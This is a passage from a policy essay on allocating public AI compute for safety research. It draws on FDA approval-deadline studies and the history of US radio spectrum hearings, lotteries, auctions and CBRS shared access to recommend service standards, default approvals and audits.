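Renewals can also crowd out newcomers. Officials know the teams that already have awards, and renewing an award takes less work than judging a new applicant. Suppose renewals use 80% of the available hours and newcomers request three times what remains. Newcomers would get a third of what they requested, compared with 71% if all requests, including renewals, were cut by the same proportion.

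The official has little reason to resist any of this. Let p be the chance that a request turns out badly, B the blame she would get for a bad award, and D the blame for answering a month late. If another month of checking would reveal the fault, she does best to approve now only when:

p × B < D

If nobody tracks lateness, D is zero and she should keep checking however small the risk. If B is 100 and D is 5, she should approve anything with less than a 5% chance of going wrong. Most of the remedies below work by raising D or lowering B.

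### How licence-like the current schemes are

The Alignment Project's one clearly licence-like feature is that applicants must supply information for due diligence, which usually means checks on an organisation's identity, finances and connections. The funders can remove any application whose information "does not satisfy the due diligence requirements", according to the AI Security Institute's guidance, which doesn't list those requirements. The guidance's condition for academic institutions is much better because applicants can check it themselves in minutes. An institution qualifies if its own country's research funding agency could fund it.

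It's hard to tell how much delay due diligence caused. AISI scheduled one week to screen expressions of interest, and the first due diligence checks had to fit into the same week. It received more than 800 applications, or about 160 per working day, so either the first checks were brief or the schedule slipped.

The fund had at least nine backers, and each could score full applications by its own criteria. One backer can't veto a project, since another can still fund it, but applicants can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen. AISI's monthly payments also depend on milestone reports. A team that wants to drop a planned experiment because a better model has appeared may have to agree on new milestones before it gets paid.

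The main legal burden at AIRR is subsidy control, which limits how far the state may favour one business over its competitors. A business has to state all its eligible project costs even for a 10,000-hour award through UKRI's *AIRR Gateway route*. The *AI open access call* caps compute for feasibility studies and industrial research at 70% of a small firm's costs and 60% of a medium-sized firm's. The caps fall to 45% and 35% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product.

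At £2 per GPU hour, that call's smallest award of 50,000 hours is worth £100,000. A medium-sized firm would need the following total budget:

Industrial research: £100,000 ÷ 0.60 ≈ £167,000, of which the firm pays £67,000.

Experimental development: £100,000 ÷ 0.35 ≈ £286,000, of which the firm pays £186,000.

How the work is classified therefore changes the firm's bill by almost £120,000. UKRI doesn't advise on individual cases and tells firms that are unsure to take independent legal advice. Five hours of a solicitor's time at an assumed £300 an hour would cost £1,500, or 7.5% of a Gateway award.

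This is slow and tiresome for a small company, but it doesn't much resemble a licence, because UKRI publishes the percentages and applies them to every firm of the same size. UKRI has more discretion in the open access call, where it reserved the right to change the assessment process "as needed" and its delivery team makes the final decision jointly with the responsible department. But it limits that discretion by sorting applications into three tiers after peer review. The top tier has priority, and UKRI can draw lots within the top and middle tiers.

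NAIRR Pilot describes several layers of management at NAIRR: a steering committee of the federal agencies that contribute resources, a programme office that sets policy, and a working group that runs the reviews and coordinates reports on usage. Only the working group has to handle individual requests, so the other layers need not delay them.

NAIRR's matching committee, on which every supplier has a seat, is more likely to delay projects. If a supplier turns down a project that could run on another machine, the team loses some time. But if only that supplier has suitable hardware, its refusal is effectively a veto. NAIRR's short updates and final report are a milder burden. They take up a team's time, but they come after the award and don't delay its first experiment.

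ACCESS is the clearest case of added conditions. After a notice from NSF in July 2025, it stopped accepting retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated researchers, according to ACCESS's allocation policies. Users also can't have links to countries or organisations on five government restriction lists, and some computing centres add their own restrictions. If one project member's email address doesn't match their employer, the team can't submit any requests, including requests to exchange credits for machine time. A safety researcher on a personal grant, who is often legally self-employed, now can't even join someone else's project.

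These rules require little judgement, so staff can apply them quickly, but the rules are harsh and can exclude the wrong people.

### What slower review protects

Some delay comes from useful safeguards. The largest ACCESS awards cost a great deal of public money. Reviewers can't assess requests from their own institution or recent collaborators, and they must miss a round's meeting if they have filed a large request in that round. Finding other reviewers takes time, but without these rules a small group of experts could divide the machines among themselves.

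ACCESS lets applicants appeal a reduced award within four weeks and expects reviewers to answer within two. For an appeal to be meaningful, the original decision needs written reasons. These also help applicants improve their next request, so a body that saved time by sending one-line refusals would probably receive more bad requests later.

Security checks are necessary before anyone handles an unreleased model, and an allocating body also needs to know who will use a million GPU hours. Subsidy control protects competing firms, since a firm that pays for its own chips can fairly complain if the state gives a rival £2.8 million of compute. These are good reasons to do particular checks on particular requests, but they don't justify doing those checks without a deadline.

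### Service standards

A service standard is a published time limit for decisions, and the allocating body reports how well it meets that limit. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* explains that legislators seldom know enough to dictate the content of an agency's decisions in advance, so they control the method or timing instead. A science minister who can't say which study of deception deserves 100,000 GPU hours can still require a decision within two weeks.

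Compute schemes publish target times for decisions, but publishing a target doesn't ensure that it is met. The Alignment Project's guidance, for example, set no consequence for missing its decision dates. A useful standard would require schemes to report the share of requests answered on time and the age of the oldest open request. It should also require them to report the refusal rate, because an official can meet any deadline by refusing requests.

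If the clock for a decision starts only when the file is complete, an official who is running late can delay it by asking for another document. A body can prevent this by allowing only one request for missing information, within the first two days.

### What deadlines did to drug approval

The strongest evidence against deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepts time limits. It has six months to review the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

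In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter of Harvard, with Zucker and Avorn, published a study of drugs approved after the law took effect. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and counted how many in each group later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. The rates were 14% for drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% for the others.

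The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed many as well. His revised figures cover 1993 to 2005, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*:

| | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 88 | 226 |
| Share with a severe safety problem | 15% | 5% |
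| Approximate number with a severe problem | 13 | 11 |

The higher rate near the deadline remained after the correction, but it depends on only about 13 drugs, so an error of four or five warnings could change the result a good deal.

In a larger, later analysis, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a longer period and more measures of harm, including safety alerts and major label changes. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may happen because reviewers under pressure shorten the last stage of the work, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

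Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They said the 2012 data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs. After they fixed both problems, the link between time limits and safety was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, had an institutional interest in the result, but that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

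Rushing also happens without formal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, compared with about 8% if they were spread evenly. The drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths.

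Harder cases don't seem to explain the pattern. It remained when the researchers accounted for the disease, the size of the market and priority status, and December's drugs were no more novel than others. American companies also didn't appear to time their applications for a lenient December review. The researchers' brief, also called *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, argues that regulators want to finish pending reviews before the new year. December approvals were especially numerous in years when the regulator had approved few drugs in earlier months.

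Together, these studies are good evidence that officials rush when a date approaches. The evidence that American review deadlines themselves harmed patients is much weaker, because it depends on which version of the data one accepts. Abolishing formal deadlines would not end the rush, as the December surge shows.

Slow review has drawbacks too. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, studied drugs approved between 1999 and 2005 and found that companies were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where FDA reviews took longer. An allocating body with long waits may likewise discourage projects it never sees. Carpenter and colleagues themselves accept that deadlines might do more good than harm if they save enough time.

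Their explanation of the pressure on reviewers fits the inequality above. A missed deadline is obvious and quickly punished, while blame for a poor decision is uncertain and may take years. Without deadlines, an agency has too little reason to hurry, but severe penalties for lateness may make it rush. For compute, missing the standard should lead to a public report and a request for more staff rather than a budget cut, which would leave fewer people to do the work.

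### What a mistaken award costs

A bad drug approval can kill people. Cohen and her colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year over their sample, though they can't say whether faster approval of good drugs saved more lives. A mistaken award of 10,000 GPU hours wastes about £20,000, and the allocating body can cancel any unused hours. Even a team with bad intentions gains little from such an award, because it could rent the same hours commercially.

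As with expert panels, extra checking is easier to justify for large awards. Suppose a check takes 20 working days and leaves one researcher, who costs £400 a day, half idle. The delay costs £4,000. If the check catches every bad award, and a bad award wastes all its hours, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of a bad award exceeds:

10,000 GPU hours: £4,000 ÷ £20,000 = 20%.

1.4 million GPU hours: £4,000 ÷ £2,800,000 ≈ 0.14%.

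Few schemes could have enough bad applicants to justify delaying every small request by a month for a check. For the largest awards, the same check is worth the delay even if almost all applicants are honest. A large team has more people idle during the check, but even ten idle researchers would raise the share of bad applicants needed to justify it to only 1.4%.

This sum counts only money, so it doesn't apply to access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off. A mistake there could lead to stolen weights or an attack on somebody else's computers, and cancelling the award wouldn't undo either. The drug studies are a fair warning for that kind of access, but they have little bearing on a small award for work on an open model that anyone can download.

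### Approval by default

Under a stricter kind of service standard, a request is decided automatically if the deadline passes without an answer. In European legal systems, an authority's silence can count as either refusal or approval, according to ACA-Europe, an association of administrative courts. Most countries use both rules, for different kinds of decision.

The European Union's Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC*, 2006) treats a business's application for permission to provide a service as approved if the authority doesn't answer within its time limit (Article 13(4)). Countries can make other arrangements for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. The authority must publish the time limit in advance, and can extend it once for a complex case if it gives its reasons before the original period ends. It must also acknowledge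 each application quickly and tell the applicant the time limit and how to seek redress.

The United States has a narrower federal rule for wireless equipment. If a local authority doesn't act within 60 days on a request for a minor change to an existing mast or base station, the request counts as approved once the company gives written notice. For most new masts, the company can instead go to court if the authority misses its deadline. This division is sensible because automatic approval applies where officials have little left to judge.

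Unlike a business permit, a GPU award uses up hours that other teams could have had, so approval by default could promise hours that don't exist. An allocating body can solve this for small awards by keeping some hours in reserve. If officials missed the deadline on 50 Gateway-sized requests in a year, the reserve would need to cover 500,000 GPU hours, or about 1% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. The body would also have to finish any legally required checks, such as subsidy control, before the automatic approval took effect.

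Larger and more dangerous requests need different defaults:

| Request | Likely cost of a wrong approval | Result if time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 GPU hours for work on open models | About £20,000 | Approval, with hours from the reserve |
| Up to 1.4 million GPU hours | Up to about £2.8 million | A small starting award, while a senior official decides on the rest |
| An unreleased model with its safeguards off | Theft of the model or harm to outsiders | No access, but written reasons and a new date |

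The last row still puts pressure on officials, because they have to explain the delay in writing.

### Conditions, audits and expiry dates

Deadlines work best when officials have less to decide, so conditions should be yes-or-no tests wherever possible. In the imagined scheme, the minister could have replaced "clear public benefit" with "the team will publish its results within a year of the award". An applicant can tell whether she can promise that, two officials would reach the same answer, and an auditor can check it later. Yes-or-no tests can't assess importance or originality, so an allocating body has to keep expert judgement for awards large enough to need it.

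Officials can approve requests quickly with less risk if they start small, as ACCESS does with its half-awards of credits and AIRR does with its trial month. Cohen and her colleagues suggest a similar approach for drugs, in which some of those approved in a busy period would go into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. After a rush of compute requests, an allocating body could release a tenth of each large award immediately and have a second person review the rest.

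For small awards, random audits can replace most of the checking. Suppose a body makes 1,000 awards and 5% of the teams misuse their hours. If it audits 50 teams chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

The audit would miss most offenders, so it needs a heavy penalty, such as losing access for three years. The penalty should apply to false statements and not to failed experiments, or teams will propose only work they already know will succeed.

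The main reason to have one decision-maker is that a request needs fewer approvals. In the example with four bodies, three of them could become advisers, which would cut the approvals needed from four to one. The advisers would have ten days to comment, and then one named official would decide with whatever advice had arrived. This is a smaller change than appointing a programme director, because the official applies published rules and doesn't choose projects by her own taste. An agency with legal responsibility for dangerous models would have to keep its veto over access to them, but it doesn't need one over a study of an open chatbot.

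Expiry dates address conditions that outlast the scandal that prompted them. A condition could lapse after two years unless the allocating body published how many requests it had stopped and why stopping them was right. Congress renewed the American drug-fee law at each of its first three expiry dates, in 1997, 2002 and 2007, and the ten-month limit for most drugs dates from the first renewal. Expiry dates can therefore lead to useful changes in a rule without making its removal likely.

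The service standard should expire as well. A staff that can answer 100 requests a month within a two-week limit might have to rush every answer at 300.

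## What hearings, lotteries and auctions for radio spectrum showed

The United States has chosen among applicants for radio frequencies by official judgement, by lottery and by auction. Compute could be shared out in any of these ways, and the American record shows roughly how long each took and what went wrong.

### Why governments assign frequencies

A receiver picks out a station by its frequency. If two stations in a city transmit on the same frequency, their signals mix and listeners may hear neither. Governments usually prevent this interference by giving one user the exclusive right to a frequency in a given area.

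American regulators distribute radio spectrum in two steps. They allocate a block of frequencies to a use, such as television, and then assign licences in that block to particular users. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has done both since 1934 for everyone except the federal government.

In the early 1920s, whoever first used a radio frequency could keep it, and the Commerce Department enforced the claim. In July 1926, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover announced that he would stop enforcing these claims. Seven months of disorder followed, until Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927. The Supreme Court later treated such disorder as natural to radio, but Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that first-come rights had worked and that the disorder began when Hoover stopped enforcing them. During those months, the Chicago Tribune still won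 a court order against a station that was encroaching on its station's signal.

### Comparative hearings

After 1927, the regulator held a comparative hearing when several applicants wanted the same frequency in the same place. Each applicant presented its case, and interested members of the public could comment, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*. The regulator then compared the applicants against its criteria and picked one. *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, an FCC staff paper (Kwerel and Strack, 2001), calls the process "quasi-judicial". Applicants improved their chances by paying lawyers and engineers to prepare applications, litigate and lobby.

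The test at hearings was the "public interest", which Congress never defined. If one applicant for a television licence promised more local news and another more children's programmes, both promises served the public, and nothing in the law made one worth more than the other. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, by Bazelon, Beider and Moore of the Congressional Budget Office, concluded that beyond some point the standard offered no way to separate claims of equal merit. Hearings took 720 days on average, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

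Winners also had to renew their licences, which for radio stations meant sending pounds of paper to Washington every three years. The FCC could cite only one radio station that had lost its licence at renewal because of what it broadcast, but a licence was so valuable that even a small risk of losing it affected broadcasters' behaviour. In the 1970s the FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, used meetings and telephone calls to press the television networks into restricting what they showed in prime time. A district court found that he had violated the First Amendment, but an appeals court threw out that judgment because the commission had taken no action definite enough for a court to review.

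Hazlett thinks this influence explains why hearings lasted so long. He compares officials to the organisers of a football match who price tickets too low and enjoy the gratitude of the people they let in. His evidence is that Congress gave up hearings first for telephone licences, where it had no programmes to influence, and kept them for broadcasting. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that broadcasters lobbied hard to keep getting free licences.

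### Coase's case for selling licences

In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that the FCC sell licences to the highest bidder. Dallas Smythe, who had been the commission's chief economist, dismissed the idea as something economists "amuse themselves" with. The economist Ronald Coase thought this reply was so weak that it helped convince him Herzel was right. Coase then made the full argument in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959).

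Officials justified government control of radio spectrum on the grounds that it was scarce. Coase pointed out that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and that buyers and sellers divide them through prices. He thought the many possible users of a frequency made prices more useful. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) gives his examples of such users as the police, a taxi service, an oil company and a film company that wants to reach its stars.

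He then separated the question of what a licence allows from the question of who gets it, which regulators had treated as one. A government can fix the frequency, place and power of a transmitter to limit interference and still sell the licence. Broadcasters were already buying and selling stations with their licences, so a market in licences already existed after the government had awarded them for free.

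He also claimed that users could bargain over interference itself. Suppose station A would lose $50,000 a year if its neighbour B raised its power, and B would gain $80,000. If A has a right to a clear signal, B can pay A $60,000 a year and both are better off. If B would gain only $30,000, it won't offer enough to cover A's loss, and its power stays low. In both cases the spectrum goes to the more valuable use, and no official has to know either figure.

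*Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) reports that regulators, politicians, industry and academic experts were hostile to spectrum auctions. Many said auctions were impossible because nobody could define airwaves as property. Others feared that a sale would end the bargain in which broadcasters served the public in return for free licences. Economists answered that a government could write any duty into a licence before selling it. They also found that the hearings had not produced the public-service programmes that were supposed to justify them.

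A third objection was that the rich would win. Kwerel and Strack replied that investors will back whoever has the best business plan, so a bidder doesn't need money of its own. This is a fair answer for a telephone company, but an obviously weaker one for a bidder that doesn't expect a profit.

### The cellular lotteries

Mobile phones made hearings impractical. The FCC divided the country into 734 areas with two licences each, or 1,468 in all. It held hearings for the first 30 areas and assigned the other 1,408 licences by lottery between 1984 and 1989. Congress had allowed lotteries for non-broadcast licences in 1981 but refused to allow auctions. Hazlett argues that lotteries were less of a threat to broadcasters' free licences than auctions, which would have implied that a licence's value belonged to the Treasury.

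The FCC tried to keep out people who weren't serious by requiring each applicant to show that it had the money and technical ability to build a telephone network, and by allowing it to enter only once in each area. Firms known as application mills then started selling the necessary engineering and financial documents. Dentists, lawyers and accountants entered, many through partnerships whose members together applied for hundreds of licences, according to New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007). Hazlett puts the total at nearly 400,000 applications, and New America at more than 320,000.

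Some arithmetic with Hazlett's figures explains the rush:

Applications per licence: 400,000 ÷ 1,408 ≈ 284.

Average value of a rural licence in 1990: $10 billion ÷ 858 ≈ $11.7 million.

Value of one chance in 284: $11.7 million ÷ 284 ≈ $41,000.

Hazlett estimates that applicants together wasted between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 per application. Even at $2,500, an entry was worth about 16 times its cost. The ratio is rough, since some areas attracted more entries than others and licence prices had risen by 1990, but a rational speculator would still have applied under any plausible correction.

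Winners could resell their licences, and some made tens of millions of dollars. Telephone companies then had to buy up local licences to build national networks, and the FCC said they probably spent over $1 billion on brokers' fees alone. The Bush administration said that the Treasury had lost $46 billion to $80 billion. That loss was a transfer from taxpayers to licence holders, whereas the applicants' paperwork and the brokers' work used up real effort.

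The lotteries were faster than hearings but still took 412 days on average, even though a draw takes minutes. They also began after most of the delay to cellular service. The FCC had already taken more than a decade to decide how to license the technology, and no method of picking winners could have recovered that time. Similarly, a two-week limit for reviewing compute requests can't recover the years a government may have spent buying a machine or settling its purpose.

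### Auctions from 1994

Congress authorised auctions in 1993. The FCC's designers had to deal with licences that are worth more together than apart. Suppose a company values licences in two neighbouring cities at $10 million each but $30 million as a pair. If the FCC sells them one after the other, the company might pay $15 million for the first, lose the second, and be left with a licence worth only $10 million to it.

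The FCC chose a new design, the simultaneous multiple-round auction. Bidders make offers on many licences at once, see the results and bid again. Every licence stays open until nobody makes a higher bid on any of them. A company that wants two licences can therefore watch the price of the second climb and move its money elsewhere before the sale of the first is final. This lowers its risk, but it may still have to buy the first licence after it no longer wants it, if nobody outbids it.

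The first sale, of ten nationwide paging licences, began on 25 July 1994 and ended four days later, after 47 rounds, with $617 million in winning bids. Pessimists had predicted that the design would fail because it was too complex. A much larger sale opened in August 1996. It covered 1,479 mobile phone licences and took 276 rounds over almost five months. By the end of 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion, according to Hazlett and his colleagues.

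Under auctions, the average time from application to award fell to 233 days, about a third of the time a hearing took. The FCC used these averages to promote its own programme, and the three methods covered different kinds of licence in different decades, but GAO, Congress's auditor, later agreed that auctions had eased the problems of hearings and lotteries.

The worst failures came from an attempt to help bidders with little money. The FCC reserved one set of mobile phone licences, the C block, for small businesses and businesses owned by women or minorities. Winners could pay over ten years at low interest rates, with only interest due for the first six. Bazelon and colleagues give the resulting prices:

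| Mobile phone licences | Who could bid | Winning bids per person covered, per megahertz |
|---|---|---|
| A and B blocks | Anyone, with limits on existing mobile operators in some areas | $0.51 |
| C block | Reserved groups only | $1.35 |
| D, E and F blocks | Anyone for D and E, reserved groups for F | $0.33 |

Part of the gap reflects the payment terms, because $1.35 paid over ten years at low interest costs less than $1.35 paid today. But credit also encouraged reckless bids, because a winner kept the gain if a licence rose in value but could go bankrupt and leave the government with much of the loss if it fell. Two winners defaulted immediately, and the FCC resold their 18 licences for roughly the same amount. Pocket Communications, the second-largest winner, then sought bankruptcy protection while owing $1.3 billion for 43 licences.

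Kwerel and Strack argue that investors bear such losses and that customers' bills needn't rise as a result. But they accept that a long legal dispute can delay service, because nobody builds a network on a licence that is still being contested in court.

### What carries over to compute

Judging radio applicants without measurable criteria was slow, but other features of the hearings made it slower. A television licence could be worth millions and its holder could expect to keep it, so the losers had good reason to contest the decision. Few teams would go to court over a £20,000 compute award. EuroHPC's experts take two weeks after a cut-off to decide on much larger requests, so expert judgement can be quick when the procedure is simple.

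Wiley's telephone calls are the more worrying precedent. A safety team that depends on renewals may soften its criticism of a model the government has just bought, even if no official asks it to. Such pressure would be easier to resist if the government published its criteria, gave written reasons for its decisions, and judged renewals on whether the team did the work rather than on what it found.

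The lotteries show the danger of allowing resale more than the danger of choosing winners by chance. The British Academy's lottery for small research grants has drawn far fewer than 400,000 entries, presumably because a winner has to carry out a project. Suppose an allocating body draws lots for awards of 10,000 GPU hours, worth £20,000 each, and one entrant in three wins. For someone with no experiment to run, an entry is worth about £6,700 if winners can sell the hours and nothing if they can't. The body should therefore tie each award to a named team and project, and check that the team isn't running other people's jobs for money.

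A ban on resale removes a way to correct mistakes. Kwerel and Strack point out that, when resale is allowed, a holder with little use for a licence can sell it to someone who needs it more. ACCESS provides part of this benefit without cash by letting researchers turn unused machine time back into credits. An allocating body could also let teams swap dates or machines without paying each other.

Long application forms do little to keep out speculators. The FCC's requirements mainly created work for the application mills, and a language model can now write a plausible research proposal for almost nothing. Timings from a short trial on the actual machine, such as NAIRR's start-up projects allow, are harder to fake than a written proposal and more useful to a reviewer.

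Auctions favour bidders with money, and this is where the lesson from radio helps safety researchers least. A company that expects to earn £150,000 from 50,000 GPU hours can bid up to £3 an hour. A non-profit's study might prevent £10 million of harm, but the benefit goes to other people, so the non-profit can bid only what its donors have given it. The investors Kwerel and Strack describe won't fund a higher bid, because they can't earn a return from a finding that a model deceives its users.

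Discounts may not solve this either. Bidders in the C block competed so hard that higher prices cancelled out the credits meant to help them. If safety teams with a 25% discount compete only with one another for a fixed number of hours, they will probably push the price up until most of the discount is gone. Small firms won in 22 of the FCC's first 27 non-broadcast auctions, but GAO found the evidence on how auctions affect small businesses less clear than the evidence on speed. Reserving hours for safety work and giving them out free would be simpler, and teams could still bid with artificial money to decide who goes first.

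Early decisions about spectrum proved very hard to reverse. In the late 1960s a congressional panel complained that broadcasters had 87% of the most usable frequencies and mobile telephony had under 1%. By 1990, licences for 50 megahertz of cellular service in cities were worth about $80 billion, while all broadcasting licences, covering 423 megahertz, were worth $11.5 billion. Each megahertz was therefore worth almost 60 times as much in mobile phones:

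($80 billion ÷ 50) ÷ ($11.5 billion ÷ 423) ≈ 59.

Existing broadcasters still kept their advantage. When digital television arrived, Congress gave each existing station an extra licence for free, and in July 1996 the House voted 408 to 16 against selling those licences. Congress extended auctions to broadcast licences in 1997 but exempted the digital licences of existing stations. Lobbying is only part of the explanation, since changing frequencies can also make equipment that millions of people own useless.

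Standing shares of compute, such as AISI's dedicated track on AIRR or a university's guaranteed portion of a machine, could last for years after the original reason for them has gone, and users who have adapted their software to the machine will resist losing them. Three-month awards avoid this problem because they end before anyone comes to depend on them. An allocating body should set an end date for each standing share when it creates the share, before anyone depends on it.

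Safety evaluations can also raise a problem much like the one the FCC had with licences that belong together. An evaluation may need GPU hours, a developer's permission and two specialists in the same month, and a team that wins only one of these cannot use it. A body that controls more than one of them could take a single request for the whole set. If different bodies control them, each could let a team return its award without penalty if it can't get the rest.

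### Spectrum lasts and compute doesn't

A radio transmission doesn't wear out its frequency. An idle hour is lost for both a frequency and a chip, but next year the frequency will be as good as ever and the chip will be a year closer to replacement. A winning bidder's licence also generally lasts ten years, according to the FCC. The same delay therefore has very different effects:

| Method | Average time to award | Compared with a ten-year licence | Compared with a 90-day compute award |
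|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 720 days | 20% of its length | 8 times its length |
| Lottery | 412 days | 11% | 4.6 times |
| Auction | 233 days | 6% | 2.6 times |

Allocation in 233 days was very fast for spectrum, but AI developers often replace their leading models sooner than that. Bodies that allocate compute and evaluation capacity can copy the auctions' clear rules, but they need to work many times faster.

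Mistakes matter much less in allocating compute than in allocating spectrum. A spectrum licence given to the wrong applicant can keep better users off a frequency for years, and resale may not fix this quickly if the holder demands too high a price. A mistaken compute award ends after three months, and the next team gets the same chips. Spending months choosing the holder of an $11.7 million licence was reasonable, but spending months on a £20,000 compute award would be wasteful.

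The reason for exclusive rights is also weaker. Two stations on one frequency can ruin each other's signals, but two teams on separate chips barely affect each other, so a compute award needn't reserve particular chips. (Even in radio, some bands work without individual licences.)

Some evaluation capacity resembles spectrum more closely than compute does. A place for an embedded evaluator inside a laboratory is scarce and valuable, may last for months, and depends on the developer's goodwill, much as a broadcaster's licence depended on the goodwill of the FCC. Slower, more careful selection makes sense for these places, provided the criteria are clearer than "the public interest" was.

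## Radio bands shared without individual licences

Hearings, lotteries and auctions choose among applicants for licences, but in some US radio bands most users never apply for one. In an unlicensed band, anyone may transmit with certified equipment that keeps to a power limit. In the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), software assigns channels on request and withdraws them when a user with higher priority needs them.

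### Unlicensed bands and Wi-Fi

In 1985 the FCC opened three bands to unlicensed radios of up to one watt. It had set these bands aside for microwave ovens, industrial heaters and similar machines, so few other users wanted them. The new radios had to spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies, which helped them tolerate interference from those machines. Manufacturers needed approval for each model, but their customers could use a radio without telling the FCC where or why.

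Engineers agreed on the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997, and Apple offered Wi-Fi in its laptops from 1999. An official judging applications in 1985 could hardly have given home wireless networks a high score, because nobody had built one. The rules limited how a radio could affect other people but let users decide what to use it for.

Wi-Fi devices share a channel by listening first and waiting if it is busy. The 2.4 GHz band has room for only three Wi-Fi channels that don't overlap. If ten equally busy households in a block of flats share one channel, each gets at most a tenth of that channel's capacity. The households can't complain to the FCC, because unlicensed users have no right to protection from interference.

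This congestion didn't stop Wi-Fi from spreading. Low power keeps the problem local, so a crowded building in Chicago has no effect on a farm in Kansas. The 2.4 GHz band has only 83.5 megahertz of spectrum, but the FCC added 300 megahertz near 5 GHz in 1997 and 1,200 megahertz at 6 GHz in 2020. Without those additions, Wi-Fi in cities would probably be much slower.

The FCC is still extending the approach. In January 2026 it approved a class of 6 GHz device that can use more power than the weakest unlicensed devices. Software calculates where these devices would interfere with existing users, and each access point must know its location and avoid the frequencies prohibited there (FCC, 2026). In August the agency proposed letting unlicensed devices communicate with satellites, according to the law-firm newsletter *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)*.

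### How CBRS gives out a channel

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) covers 3.55 to 3.7 GHz. The rules in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2026) protect incumbents, such as naval radars and some satellite ground stations, from interference by all other users. They also protect priority licensees, who bought 10-megahertz channels county by county, from interference by general users. General users pay nothing for spectrum and may use any that incumbents and priority licensees leave free, including priority channels that the licensees aren't using. No county can have more than seven priority channels, so at least 80 of the band's 150 megahertz are always outside the priority licences.

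When a rural internet provider puts up a base station as a general user, the station registers its location with a spectrum access system, which is software run by an FCC-authorised company. The station checks how much power it could use on a channel, then requests a grant. According to Google Cloud, which runs one of these systems, the systems exchange data every night and divide up the permitted power, keeping a small reserve for newcomers. If the request fits within the reserve, the station can usually transmit immediately. Otherwise it has to wait for the next nightly run to finish. The run takes three hours, so the wait is between three hours and a day. These times follow from the stated procedure, not from measurements.

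Sensors near the coast monitor for naval radar. When one detects a signal, the access system has 300 seconds to confirm that the affected stations have stopped transmitting or moved to a free channel. A station must comply with the system's command to stop or move within 60 seconds, according to *The FCC Seeks Comment on Proposed Changes to the 3.5 GHz Band*.

For years, stations far from any radar also had to check in every five minutes or stop transmitting, which burdened users more than protecting the radars required. NTIA (2023), the agency that manages federal spectrum, asked the FCC to let stations outside the protected neighbourhoods go 24 hours between authorisations. The protected areas shrank in 2024. Communications Daily's *Recent CBRS Updates Could Mean 'Dramatic Improvement' for Users* (2024) reported that 72 million people would get access with little or no interruption, and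 that most access systems would require a check-in only every six hours.

### Whether the band is underused

By May 2026 the band had more than 440,000 base stations and 1.3 million grants, according to Keller and Heckman's *Communications and Technology Alert*. That is only about 2% more stations than the 432,500 that WInnForum's *Inside the CBRS Ecosystem* (2025) reported the previous August. In July 2026, 96.3% of stations were using general access, according to Neenan's *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (2026), though the figure comes from one company's access system.

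The main use is home internet. Radios from one manufacturer, Tarana, connect about 150,000 homes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Could Be Key to Scaling Fixed Wireless Broadband* (2026). Small providers can enter the market without buying expensive national licences.

Mobile phone companies think this is a poor use of valuable spectrum. Their trade association, CTIA, argues that low power and the risk of interruption have left the band underused. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* (2026) reports that Verizon wants higher power limits and that AT&T has proposed auctioning the band and moving the band's users elsewhere. In the same article, Arpan Sura, an adviser to the FCC's chairman, questioned whether the number of devices is a good measure of use. His doubt is reasonable, because a station that sends almost nothing counts as much as one that serves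 a whole village. But the companies that call the band underused also want more of it for themselves, and neither side's device counts measure how much traffic it carries.

Higher power would help some users at the expense of others. In open space, a transmitter with 32 times the power covers about 32 times the area, so it can serve customers more cheaply but also interferes with many more neighbours. The FCC asked for comments on higher limits in August 2024, and the question was still open in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026). It isn't on the agency's December agenda. A budget law of July 2025 requires the FCC to auction 800 megahertz of spectrum and doesn't exempt CBRS, so general users can't be sure of keeping their access.

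They also depend on a few companies to run the software. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) reported that Google will close its access system in June 2027. By June 2026, one competitor, Federated Wireless, handled 83% of the devices. An allocating body that automated its decisions would be wise to pay for the software itself, because companies may not profit from running it.

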